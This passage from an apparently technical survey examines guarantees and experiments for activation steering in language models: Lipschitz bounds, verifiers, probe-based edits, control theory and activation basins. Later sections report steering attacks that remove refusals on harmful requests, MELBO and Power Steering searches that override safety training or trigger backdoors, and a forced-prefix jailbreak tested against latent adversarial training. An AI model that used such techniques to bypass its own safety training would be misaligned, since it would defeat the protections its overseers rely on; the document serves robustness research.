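Looser limits mostly helped, although the crescents came out best at L = 0.5. The impossibility results explain very little of the error at L = 0.1. With a stretching limit of 4 × 10⁴, only about 0.001% of the outputs have to fall in a gap of width 1, yet the flow's error on the separate squares was 30%. To use the full limit, all 100 blocks would have to stretch the same small set of codes as far as they can, and training apparently doesn't find such a solution. Limiting each block can therefore reduce accuracy much more than the resulting limit on the whole map requires.

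### Training for larger margins

A small constant L is more useful in a classifier, which doesn't have to reproduce a whole distribution. As with greedy decoding, an edit shorter than M/(√2 · L) can't change the classifier's answer, where M is the gap between the top two scores. A small L isn't enough by itself, because dividing all scores by L gives any classifier a constant of 1 but also divides M by L, so the guaranteed length stays the same.

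*Lipschitz Thinking* therefore treats fixing the constant and training for large margins as separate tasks. One way to fix the constant is to add a penalty to the training loss that pulls all singular values of each weight matrix toward 1, but training only brings them close to 1, so the penalty doesn't strictly limit the constant. A stricter method computes each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, so multiplying by it preserves distances. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, regardless of depth.

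For the second task, the training loss can include the term

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M),

where M is now the lead of the correct class. The term disappears once the model guarantees the correct answer for all edits up to length ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, this requires a lead of 0.71. A model trained only to be correct might stop at a lead of 0.01, which guarantees the answer only for edits up to 0.007. After training, the certificate for a new input takes a single run of the model, whereas certificates based on added noise need many runs. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

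Dividing the logits by a constant does not affect greedy decoding, but it does affect sampling, because it moves the token probabilities closer together. The guarantees also still cover only very small edits. Du and colleagues measured a median lead of 5.9 at matching steps in other models. With the Euclidean constant of about 81 calculated above for the 10-Lipschitz transformer, a lead of that size would protect the next token only against edits of length up to 0.05, or 0.2% of the largest possible activation length. *Lipschitz Thinking*, which appeared in October 2026, reports no known transformer with certificates for edits as large as those that convolutional image classifiers can withstand, and describes Lipschitz transformers as better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

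## Certificates computed for a particular model or edit

Most people who steer a model use one that somebody else trained without any bound. For such a model, a program called a verifier can calculate a certificate from the weights and a specific input. Other methods set a condition for the edited activation and solve for an edit that meets it. Both approaches can give exact guarantees, but the guarantees cover different quantities, from the logits to the score of a small classifier attached to one layer.

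### Carrying a set of activations through a network

A verifier computes with a set containing every activation an allowed edit could produce, instead of a single activation. After each layer, it finds a new set containing every possible output of that layer, so the last set contains all possible logits. If the lowest possible logit of the top token is above the highest possible logit of every other token, no allowed edit can change the greedy choice. If no logit can move by more than B, the KL divergence is at most ½B², by the earlier limit.

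The simplest sets are boxes, which give each entry of the activation its own interval. Using them is called interval bound propagation. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons that computes

z = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and an edit can move each entry by up to 0.1. The first neuron then lies between 2.8 and 3.2 and the second between 0.8 and 1.2. Subtracting the intervals puts z between 1.6 and 2.4. The actual range is narrower. Both neurons are active here, so z = 2h₂, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The interval calculation gets 1.6 by combining the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, but no single edit produces both.

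Linear relaxation avoids this error by tracking how each neuron depends on the original edit. It bounds each neuron's value above and below by linear functions of that edit. These bounds are exact if no ReLU's input can change sign. If the input x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU's output is at least 0 and at most u(x − l)/(u − l). At the activation (1, 1), the second neuron's input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output is at most ½(h₁ − h₂) + 0.1. Substituting this bound gives z ≥ ½h₁ + 1.5h₂ − 0.1, so z is at least 1.7.

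| Activation | Intervals | Linear relaxation | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.6 to 2.2 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

At (1, 1), neither method could prove that z stays above 1.75, although it does. A verifier can therefore fail to find a certificate even when no harmful edit exists.

#### Growth with depth

Boxes grow quickly because a matrix widens each interval according to the absolute values of its weights, so positive and negative contributions no longer cancel. A random 768 × 768 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1/√768 leaves the length of a typical vector about the same and roughly doubles the length of the vector it stretches most, but it makes the intervals about 22 times as wide. After ten such matrices, the intervals are about 3 × 10¹³ times as wide as at the start, while the true range of each entry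 is about 22 times as wide.

Linear relaxation would handle these ten matrices exactly. If there are ReLUs between the matrices, each uncertain ReLU leaves a gap between the two linear functions that bound it, and later layers can enlarge that gap. Attention adds gaps because it multiplies uncertain activations by each other and applies a softmax to the results.

Boxes also fit Euclidean limits poorly. The smallest box that contains all edits of length ε has corners at a distance of ε√d, or 40ε in GPT-2-XL, so the verifier has to allow for edits much longer than intended.

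A much smaller set is enough if only the strength of one steering vector varies. The possible activations then form a line segment, which a network of matrices and ReLUs turns into a chain of straight pieces. In the example above, suppose the activation is (1, 0.5 + γ), where γ is the steering strength. Then z equals 1 + 2γ up to γ = 0.5 and 1.5 + γ after that, so its exact range for strengths from 0 to 1 is 1 to 2.5. The same calculation works for a straight line between two latent codes if the image generator contains only matrices and ReLUs. But the number of pieces can grow rapidly with depth. Softmax and normalization also bend the pieces into curves, so a transformer again needs approximate sets.

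### Long contexts in recurrent networks

Sets can also grow as a model reads more text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied this in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and summarize the text in a fixed-size state. They consider edits to the vectors that represent the tokens, and look for certificates that hold for contexts of any length. Most earlier verifiers for sequence models work on an input of a given length and need more computation as that length grows.

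Whether boxes can provide them depends on how the network updates its state. In Mamba, each entry of the state follows

h ← a·h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on recent tokens. Multiplying by a nonnegative number keeps an interval in order. Xie and Alanwar prove that, once the ranges of a and u are known, repeating the update adds no further looseness. For example, let a lie between 0.88 and 0.92 and u between 0.9 and 1.1. Their formula for long contexts then gives an interval from 6.25 to 13.75. Once h is inside it, no allowed edit to any later token can move it out. The true long-run range is 7.5 to 13.75. The ranges of a and u can themselves be very loose, though, and in their ordinarily trained models this made the final bounds loose too.

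Boxes give loose bounds when the update rotates the state. In one of their examples, every token turns a two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. A box around a rotated box needs longer sides, so the interval calculation enlarges the box by 20% per token. If edits can change each input by up to ε, the true state never moves more than 4.7ε from zero, but after 50 tokens the box allows each entry to move by about 23,000ε. Replacing the box with a disk avoids this growth in this example because rotating a disk doesn't change its shape.

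LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs, can fail in a similar way. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM in which the effect of any edit dies out, but the intervals for its outputs eventually become at least 0.94 wide, however small the edits are. An LSTM's outputs can only lie between −1 and 1, so this is almost half the possible range. Making the edits ten times smaller only delays the growth by a roughly constant number of tokens.

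They also measured how the certified radius for a single token depends on its distance from the end of the text. This radius is the largest edit to the token that provably leaves the model's answer unchanged. In trained GRUs, boxes became uninformative after a few dozen tokens. Zonotopes, which also record how entries vary together, gave certificates at longer distances when they kept more of these relationships. Some still gave a certificate at 1,024 tokens, the longest distance tested.

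Training can also help. Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU models to keep their answers about a document when any number of copies of an edited text came before it. On one task, these certificates covered almost as many documents as certificates for the document alone, and accuracy on unedited inputs was above 80%. With Mamba, accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. All of these certificates are for exact arithmetic, not for a deployed model that rounds to 32 bits. Du and colleagues found that rounding alone can change a language model's greedy output.

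### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Verifiers bound the effects of a given set of edits. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) instead starts with a condition on the activation and calculates the smallest edit that satisfies it. It defines the condition with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as toxicity, from an activation. The probe computes a weighted sum w·h of the activation's entries and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function.

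The user sets a maximum score p. If the score is already low enough, the method leaves the activation alone. Otherwise, w·h has to fall to ln(p/(1 − p)). An edit δ can change w·h by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, and it achieves this only when it is parallel to w. The smallest sufficient edit is therefore

δ = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·h] · w/‖w‖².

If w has length 2 and w·h = 1, the score is 0.73. Lowering it to 0.1 takes an edit of length 1.6, and lowering it to 0.005 takes one of length 3.1. The same method applies to raising a score to a required minimum. Cheng and Amo Alonso train a separate probe for each layer and apply the formula at every layer after the eighth, for each token the model generates. They minimize the edit at each layer separately because minimizing the total over all layers would be much harder. The combined edit may therefore be larger than necessary, but the activation still meets the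 limit on every probe's score.

This guarantee is exact, and the only probability in it is the probe's estimate of toxicity. With p = 0.005, the probe gives every edited activation a toxicity probability of at most 0.5%, but more than 0.5% of the texts may still be toxic. The formula also doesn't limit the length of the edit, so it doesn't bound the change in next-token probabilities.

A probe that is always right on ordinary text may still be useless for control. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal on ordinary text, and the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads only the second entry predicts the text perfectly, but an edit based on it changes only that entry, so the text stays the same. Cheng and Amo Alonso require the probe to be correct at every activation the model can reach, so that controlling the activation guarantees control of the text. They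 acknowledge that this condition rarely holds in practice.

#### How far the text follows

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, more than 80% for negative sentiment and almost 100% for telling English from Spanish. After the edits, the probe scores fell within the chosen ranges for all models and tasks, as the formula requires.

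The texts followed the limits less closely. Stricter limits steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative texts, but even the strictest didn't eliminate them. Switching from English to Spanish worked almost perfectly. For toxicity and sentiment, the classifier that scored the results had also labeled the probes' training texts, so the reductions may partly reflect its errors. Text quality, measured by how well another language model could predict the text, changed little.

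The English-to-Spanish method was less reliable on prompts unlike the probes' training data. The table shows the average probability a language classifier assigned to the output being Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

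Gemma often wrote in other Romance languages, such as French or Portuguese. The formula had still moved its activations to the Spanish side of every probe, so the guarantee held even when the text was in the wrong language.

### Steering as feedback control

LiSeCo corrects each layer without accounting for how later layers will transform the correction. Control theory has standard tools for systems in which corrections carry over from step to step, and two groups have applied them to the layers of a language model.

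*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that several common steering methods act as proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the current error. Here the error is the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts, one with the desired behavior and one without. Proportional controllers are known to leave some error uncorrected when there is a constant disturbance. For example, if each layer adds 1 to the error and the controller removes half of the existing error, the error settles at 2, where the controller removes as much as the layer adds.

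Nguyen and colleagues add two terms to the steering vector. The first is proportional to the sum of the errors at earlier layers and removes the error left by proportional steering. The second is proportional to the latest change in the error and reduces overshooting. In a randomly initialized network with 150 layers, the error left by proportional steering fell to almost zero.

Their stability results describe the average error over many prompts. If half of the activations miss the target by 10 in one direction and the other half by 10 in the opposite direction, the average error is zero. The theory therefore doesn't certify the activation for any particular prompt, or the text the model generates from it.

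#### Accounting for later layers

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use a model of how each layer transforms an edit. They approximate layer k by its Jacobian A_k at the average activation of prompts with the desired behavior. If e_k is the deviation from this average and u_k is the edit, then

e_(k+1) ≈ A_k e_k + u_k.

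The linear quadratic regulator, a classical method, finds the edits that minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared edit lengths over all layers. It works backward from the last layer to compute a matrix K_k for each layer. During generation, the edit is (β_k − v_k·h_k) K_k v_k, where h_k is the activation, v_k is a steering vector of length 1, and β_k is the desired value of v_k·h_k. The edit shrinks to zero as v_k·h_k approaches β_k.

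The matrices come from one set of average activations, so the method works best if a layer's Jacobian is similar for other prompts. To test this, Skifstad and colleagues calculated 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and compared the output directions each amplifies most. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

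These scores show some shared structure, but they are a weak test of linearity. Multiplying a Jacobian by 10 doesn't change its score. The score also doesn't depend on which input directions produce the output. For example, if one Jacobian responds only to the first entry of an activation and another only to the second, they still get a perfect score if both responses point the same way.

The paper's theorem accounts for the approximation error by assuming, as in the derivative-based budget for steering strength, that the part of a layer's response that the Jacobian misses is at most ½L_k‖e_k‖². The deviation then stays bounded if the corrected layers shrink it faster than this error enlarges it. Suppose the linear part multiplies the deviation by 0.9 at every layer and L_k = 0.01. Ignoring other errors, the bound on the next layer's deviation is 0.9‖e‖ + 0.005‖e‖². This bound shrinks from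 layer to layer if the deviation starts below 20 and grows if it starts above 20.

Skifstad and colleagues estimate L_k as the largest value observed in a sample of runs. With 100 independent samples, a new prompt from the same source has about a 1% chance of exceeding this maximum at any given layer, and up to a 26% chance of exceeding it at one or more of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. The estimated bound held at every layer in ten test runs. It became looser for Japanese and adversarial prompts, although the actual deviations remained stable.

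The theorem also assumes that the edit, −K_k e_k, responds to the whole deviation e_k, but the steering method responds only to the error along v_k. So even a proven L_k wouldn't directly give a certificate for the steering method.

It performs well as a steering method. It reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.2% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.1% to 0.1% in Llama-3-8B, with little effect on a general knowledge test. However, making Qwen-2.5-14B more truthful lowered its score on the same test from 79% to 72%.

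Another experiment shows that controlling an activation can determine behavior only loosely. Skifstad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B away from refusing 104 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 0%, but only 14% of the replies provided the requested content. Editing every token position instead of only the last one raised that share to 77%.

### From a latent margin to a safe path

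In robot planning, the output is a path, which a program can check directly for safety. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) uses a flow-matching generator that turns a latent code z into a series of waypoints. Different codes produce different routes, such as one above an obstacle and one below it. A barrier function b gives each point a safety value, for example its distance from the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. A path's margin m(z) is essentially the lowest value among its waypoints.

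If the generator has a Lipschitz constant L_τ and the barrier function has a constant L_b, then

|m(z) − m(z′)| ≤ L_b L_τ ‖z − z′‖.

This guarantees a property of the output directly from the size of a latent edit. With L_b = 1, L_τ = 5 and a margin of 0.5, every edit shorter than 0.1 leaves all waypoints safe.

L_b is often easy to prove, because a distance function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that L_τ is finite in the region of latent codes they use. Their training loss encourages nearby codes to produce similar paths but doesn't guarantee it. One could calculate a bound on L_τ from the generator's velocity network. If the velocity has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the path and M with respect to the code, two paths that start from the same noise end at most M(e^L − 1)/L times as far apart as their codes. For L = 10 and M = 1, this factor is about 2,200,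 so a margin of 0.5 would guarantee safety only for edits shorter than about 0.0002.

Zhang and colleagues' method has two stages, and its final certificate doesn't rely on this Lipschitz bound. The first stage moves the code in a direction that increases the margin. They prove that this stage reaches a safe path in finite time if the code stays within the chosen region and the margin's gradient never becomes too small while the path is unsafe. The proof assumes continuous motion, but the program takes discrete steps and sometimes only estimates the gradient.

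The second stage decodes the code into waypoints and moves any that are still unsafe. It uses the smallest corrections that satisfy a condition on how quickly b must rise. Under the usual assumptions for such controllers, every waypoint becomes safe within a known time. If the first stage leaves a smaller shortfall, the limits on this time and on the total size of the corrections are lower. With an exponent of ½ in the condition, reducing the initial shortfall to a quarter halves the limit on the correction time, apart from a fixed waiting period, and divides the limit on the total squared correction by eight. In tests on navigation and robot arms, the two stages reached the goal more often than methods that only correct the waypoints.

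The main guarantees cover only the waypoints, so an obstacle could still lie between two of them. If neighboring waypoints are at most 0.2 apart, every point on the straight line between them is within 0.1 of a waypoint. If b also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a margin above 0.1 at every waypoint makes the whole planned path safe, whatever the generator's Lipschitz constant is.

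## Perturbation experiments on language models

Anyone who can run a model can measure how a particular edit changes its output on a particular prompt. Many researchers have compared edits of equal length in different directions. These experiments can't prove a bound, because they cover only the edits tested. But any valid bound must be at least as large as the largest effect they find, and they also show where the output tends to change suddenly.

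### Random vectors as a control

Turner and colleagues used random vectors to test whether GPT-2-XL responds to the direction of a steering vector or only to its length. They filled a vector with normally distributed random numbers, rescaled it at each token position to the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, and added it at layer 20. At a strength of 1, either vector is roughly as long as the activation. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector did (measured by KL divergence), but the generated text looked much the same as unedited text. A random vector ten times as long changed the text noticeably but left it coherent. A vector made from a meaningless string of letters did far more harm, disrupting the text even at the original length.

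The KL divergence is a poor guide to what a reader would notice. In one test, a steering vector for weddings made the word "bride" about five times as likely on average. If a token's probability rises from 0.13% to 0.65% and all other probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.003 nats. A random vector can produce a much larger divergence by shifting a little probability among thousands of unrelated tokens.

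Later experiments mostly found that random directions have the weakest effects. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, edited the last token's activation after the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. Moving it toward the activation of an unrelated text changed the output sooner than moving it toward a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Directions drawn uniformly at random had much less effect than either.

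In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from an activation x toward another activation y gives (1 − α)x + αy, so the edit also removes part of x. They compared this with adding the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves x in place. Averaged over about 2 million tokens, edits that removed part of x had larger effects than edits of the same length that didn't. Edits that left x in place had similar effects whether the two activations came from real text or from a random distribution with the same covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result about directions.

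The new comparison also explained most of a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Replacing an activation with its approximation changes GPT-2's predictions much more than a completely random edit of the same length, which had made the approximation errors look pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this gap, but it mostly disappeared when they used differences between activations as the baseline. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, though results varied at other layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector, which is another reason not to expect these errors to act like random noise.

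How directions rank by safety can also depend on the length of the edit. Some sparse autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the errors of these autoencoders, the output changed little up to a length of about 50 and then changed rapidly. For comparison, two activations at that layer are 82 apart on average. In a test at length 20, these directions would have ranked among the safest.

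#### How much direction matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations toward a chosen direction, keeping their length constant. They tested Gemma-2-9B and five other models, usually editing the last token's activation at layer 2 and measuring how far the activation near the end of the model moved. When they measured the change by KL divergence instead, the models were up to about 70 times as sensitive to the most responsive directions as to the least responsive ones.

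They also compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two concepts. Suppose two directions reach a given output change at the same edit size. In their model of the response, an equal mixture then has to be larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p),

where p is a number they fit to the measurements. If p = 2, the factor is 1 and mixtures work as well as single directions. This is also what a quadratic approximation such as δᵀGδ would predict. Random directions had a p of about 2, while concept directions had a median of 2.3, for a factor of 1.05. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take this as evidence that models suppress small errors while staying responsive to meaningful changes. The difference of 5% is consistent across models, but it is tiny compared with the 70-fold range between directions.

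Turner and colleagues' finding that a random vector had the larger effect is therefore unusual. Their experiment differs from the later ones in several ways.

| Study | Model and layer | Edited positions | Kind of edit | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, 20 | Start of prompt | Added vector, about as long as the activation | KL |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Smallest GPT-2, 1 | Last | Added vector or rotation | Mainly KL |
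| Lee and Heimersheim | Smallest GPT-2, mainly 6 | All | Added vector, length up to 101 | Mean KL |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B, 2 | Last | Rotation | Mainly distance in a late layer |

Two differences seem especially relevant. Turner and colleagues edited the start of the prompt, so most of the effect had to reach the prediction through attention, whereas the later studies edited the position where they read the output. Turner and colleagues also tested only one anger vector. Even in Gemma, where the wealth and gender directions had larger effects than random ones overall, this was not true for up to 37% of prompts at some angles. Repeating the anger experiment at the last position, with many steering vectors, would help separate these explanations.

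### Flat regions and sharp edges

The output changes unevenly as an edit gets longer. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer. They ran the model with the mixture A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activation moved from its value at α = 0.

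One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The output barely changed at first, jumped in the middle, and then barely changed again. When two prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations lie in stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that dissimilar prompts usually lie in different regions. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) describe the same pattern of long flat stretches and a sudden change in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*.

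These regions are much larger than the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. As the mixture moved between two dissimilar prompts, it typically crossed one visible edge, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign. Crossing a boundary between linear pieces therefore usually has little effect on the output, and a verifier that tracks every such boundary spends a lot of computation on boundaries that hardly matter.

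The edges become sharper with training and scale. Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In models with random weights, the output moved almost in a straight line from one end to the other. The steepest part was steeper after more training and in larger models. Sharpening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Maps of the output over two-dimensional slices suggest that edges sharpen during training and that some regions may also split.

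Janiak and colleagues divide each distance by the total distance between the two outputs, so their curves show how concentrated the change is but not its size. For a given total change, a sharper edge means a higher local Lipschitz constant at the edge and a lower one elsewhere. If edges continue to sharpen in larger models, typical measurements will make edits look safer even as worst-case sensitivity increases.

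The pattern is common but may not be universal. Edits after the seventh layer gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but reported Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations, so the exception may depend on the version of Gemma or the kind of edit.

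Flat regions can be large. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations toward random ones, the KL divergence hardly changed until about 40 degrees, where the edit is 68% as long as the activation. When they started from a random activation instead, the output began to change immediately, even though the random activations had the same mean and covariance as real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried to build more realistic activations from directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The resulting activations resembled real ones in some tests but had no flat region around them.

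### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions in more detail in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved an activation x along a circle around the origin, which keeps its length constant:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, u is a perpendicular direction of length 1, and θ is the angle. They passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. The input moves at speed ‖x‖, so the output speed divided by ‖x‖ is the factor by which the layers stretch a small edit along the circle. If ‖x‖ is 10 and the output speed is 5, small edits along the circle at that point shrink by half.

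Natural activations lay in low-speed regions, and speed peaked about 90 degrees away on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call these regions attracting basins and suggest that the layers push slightly wrong activations back toward places that produce coherent text. The speed measurements support this only in part. They compare speeds at different points on a circle, so the layers may stretch edits less in a basin than elsewhere without shrinking them.

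To test whether natural activations are special, Finlayson and colleagues generated three kinds of synthetic ones. "Norm-matched" activations pointed in random directions but had lengths typical of natural activations. "Gaussian" activations were random vectors with the mean and covariance of natural activations. "Shuffled" activations took each entry from a different natural activation. The speed at a single activation didn't distinguish natural from synthetic. But when a circle passed through two natural activations, the speed usually peaked between them, which the researchers call a barrier. Two Gaussian or two shuffled activations generally shared one basin.

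They measured the height of this barrier in 128 new natural pairs and compared it with the height in Gaussian and shuffled pairs. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, so 0.5 would mean that neither kind tends to have the higher barrier.

| Model | AUROC against shuffled pairs | AUROC against Gaussian pairs |
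|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |

Natural activations also usually grew in length from one layer to the next, while many synthetic ones shrank. At the best layer of each model, this change in length alone separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, but it barely separated them at some early and late layers. After passing through several layers, synthetic activations began to grow at the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues see this as further evidence of error correction.

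#### Moving an activation across a barrier

Many token positions in Llama 3 8B Instruct had two basins along the steering direction for refusal, one containing activations from ordinary answers and the other containing activations from refusals. Finlayson and colleagues asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and edited only the first token position of its response, moving the activation to the lowest-speed point of the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the unedited activations of later tokens also tended to lie in refusal basins.

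Steering usually adds a weaker vector at every position, so this example shows that the number of edited positions is a poor guide to the effect on a whole reply. It is weaker evidence that the basins themselves maintain the refusal, because once the model has written the first words of a refusal, later activations would probably resemble those of other refusals anyway. The paper also gives only an example of the effect, without a success rate.

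In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek texts lay in separate basins, and the English basin was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues added a vector pointing from English to Chinese at layer 16 and checked whether the most likely next token was Chinese. For each activation, they chose the steering strength that moved it to the deepest low-speed point in the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, they assumed the text was already Chinese and left the activation unchanged.

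The table compares this method with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. "Wrong" is the share of tokens clearly in another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: wrong | Web: Chinese | Web: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
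| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 activations | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adapted to basins | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On web pages, the adaptive method reduced the share of wrong tokens by 19% compared with the tuned strength. This is 37% of the improvement that the best possible choice would bring, compared with only 9% on Wikipedia. The gains are statistically significant and show that the location of the basins contains useful information. They don't show that basins are the best explanation, because the method wasn't compared with other ways of adapting the strength to each activation, such as scaling it to the activation's length.

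### What derivatives in a flat region miss

Suppose that steering with strength γ changes the logits by a vector of length

1/(1 + e^(−40(γ − 0.5))).

This function is almost flat up to about γ = 0.4, rises steeply around 0.5, and is flat again after about 0.6. At γ = 0, its first derivative is 8 × 10⁻⁸ and its second derivative is 3 × 10⁻⁶. An estimate from these derivatives gives a logit change of less than 10⁻⁶ at γ = 0.6, but the actual change is 0.98. Near the steep rise, the second derivative reaches 154, about 50 million times its value at γ = 0.

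Azizi and colleagues choose a steering strength by sampling derivatives, which can miss such an edge. The linearity radius can miss it too. If natural activations lie in flat regions and the edges lie between those regions, measuring at more prompts will still miss the edges, because every measurement is taken in a flat region.

Measuring the output at points along the whole path of an edit can reveal a sudden jump for one prompt and one direction. Janiak and colleagues needed only 50 runs per pair to see the jump. A jump that falls between two runs still makes their outputs differ, unless the output returns to its earlier value before the second run. This test is practical for a steering vector already chosen, but it can't cover every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

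### Searching for the most disruptive edit

Random sampling is a very poor way to find a rare bad direction. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL, a random edit of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.025 along any given direction. If the output changes only when this component exceeds 0.5, fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ such edits will change it, even though an edit along that direction would do so at a length just over 0.5.

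Researchers can use an optimizer to search for such directions. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced MELBO, a method that adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and optimizes its direction to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The method needs no examples of the behaviors it finds. From a single prompt, it found vectors that overrode a model's safety training and others that activated backdoors, which are behaviors a model has learned to show only after a hidden trigger.

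In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, two people replicated the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in a week. They trained 128 vectors on the prompt "How can I make a bomb?" and found several that corresponded to recognizable features.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* describes Power Steering, a method that searches for steering vectors using the Jacobian from an early layer to a later one. The Jacobian's leading singular vector is the direction in which a very small edit has the largest effect on the later layer. Power Steering came close to MELBO on logit-based measures with a fraction of the compute, but MELBO had a modest advantage in evaluations of generated text. Starting from one prompt about a phishing email, Power Steering found vectors that reduced refusals for several other kinds of harmful requests.

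So derivatives can help find sensitive directions even if they don't show how far away the edge is. Both searches can also disprove a claimed guarantee by finding an edit that changes the output more than the certificate allows. A failed search doesn't prove the guarantee, because the optimizer may have missed a worse direction. Both searches maximize the change in activations rather than the chance of harmful behavior.

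#### Training against the search

Latent adversarial training uses such searches to make models more robust. During training, an optimizer looks for small edits to the activations that cause harmful behavior, and the model learns to behave well despite them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way. The tests used 572 harmful requests and two attacks. One forced the model to begin its answer with the word "Here", and the other steered it away from refusal.

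| Model | No attack | Starting with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The numbers are the share of requests for which the attack succeeded, judged by searching the replies for certain phrases. The training stopped the first attack completely but had little effect on the second. It may still have worked at the edit sizes it used, because steering changes every token position and may have moved the activations further than any edit during training. Testing this would require repeating the steering attack at the length limit used in training.

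### Steered activations match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues also prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. A model accepts only finitely many prompts because their length is limited, so the activations they produce at any given layer are a finite set of points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points, and it is very unlikely to land exactly on another.

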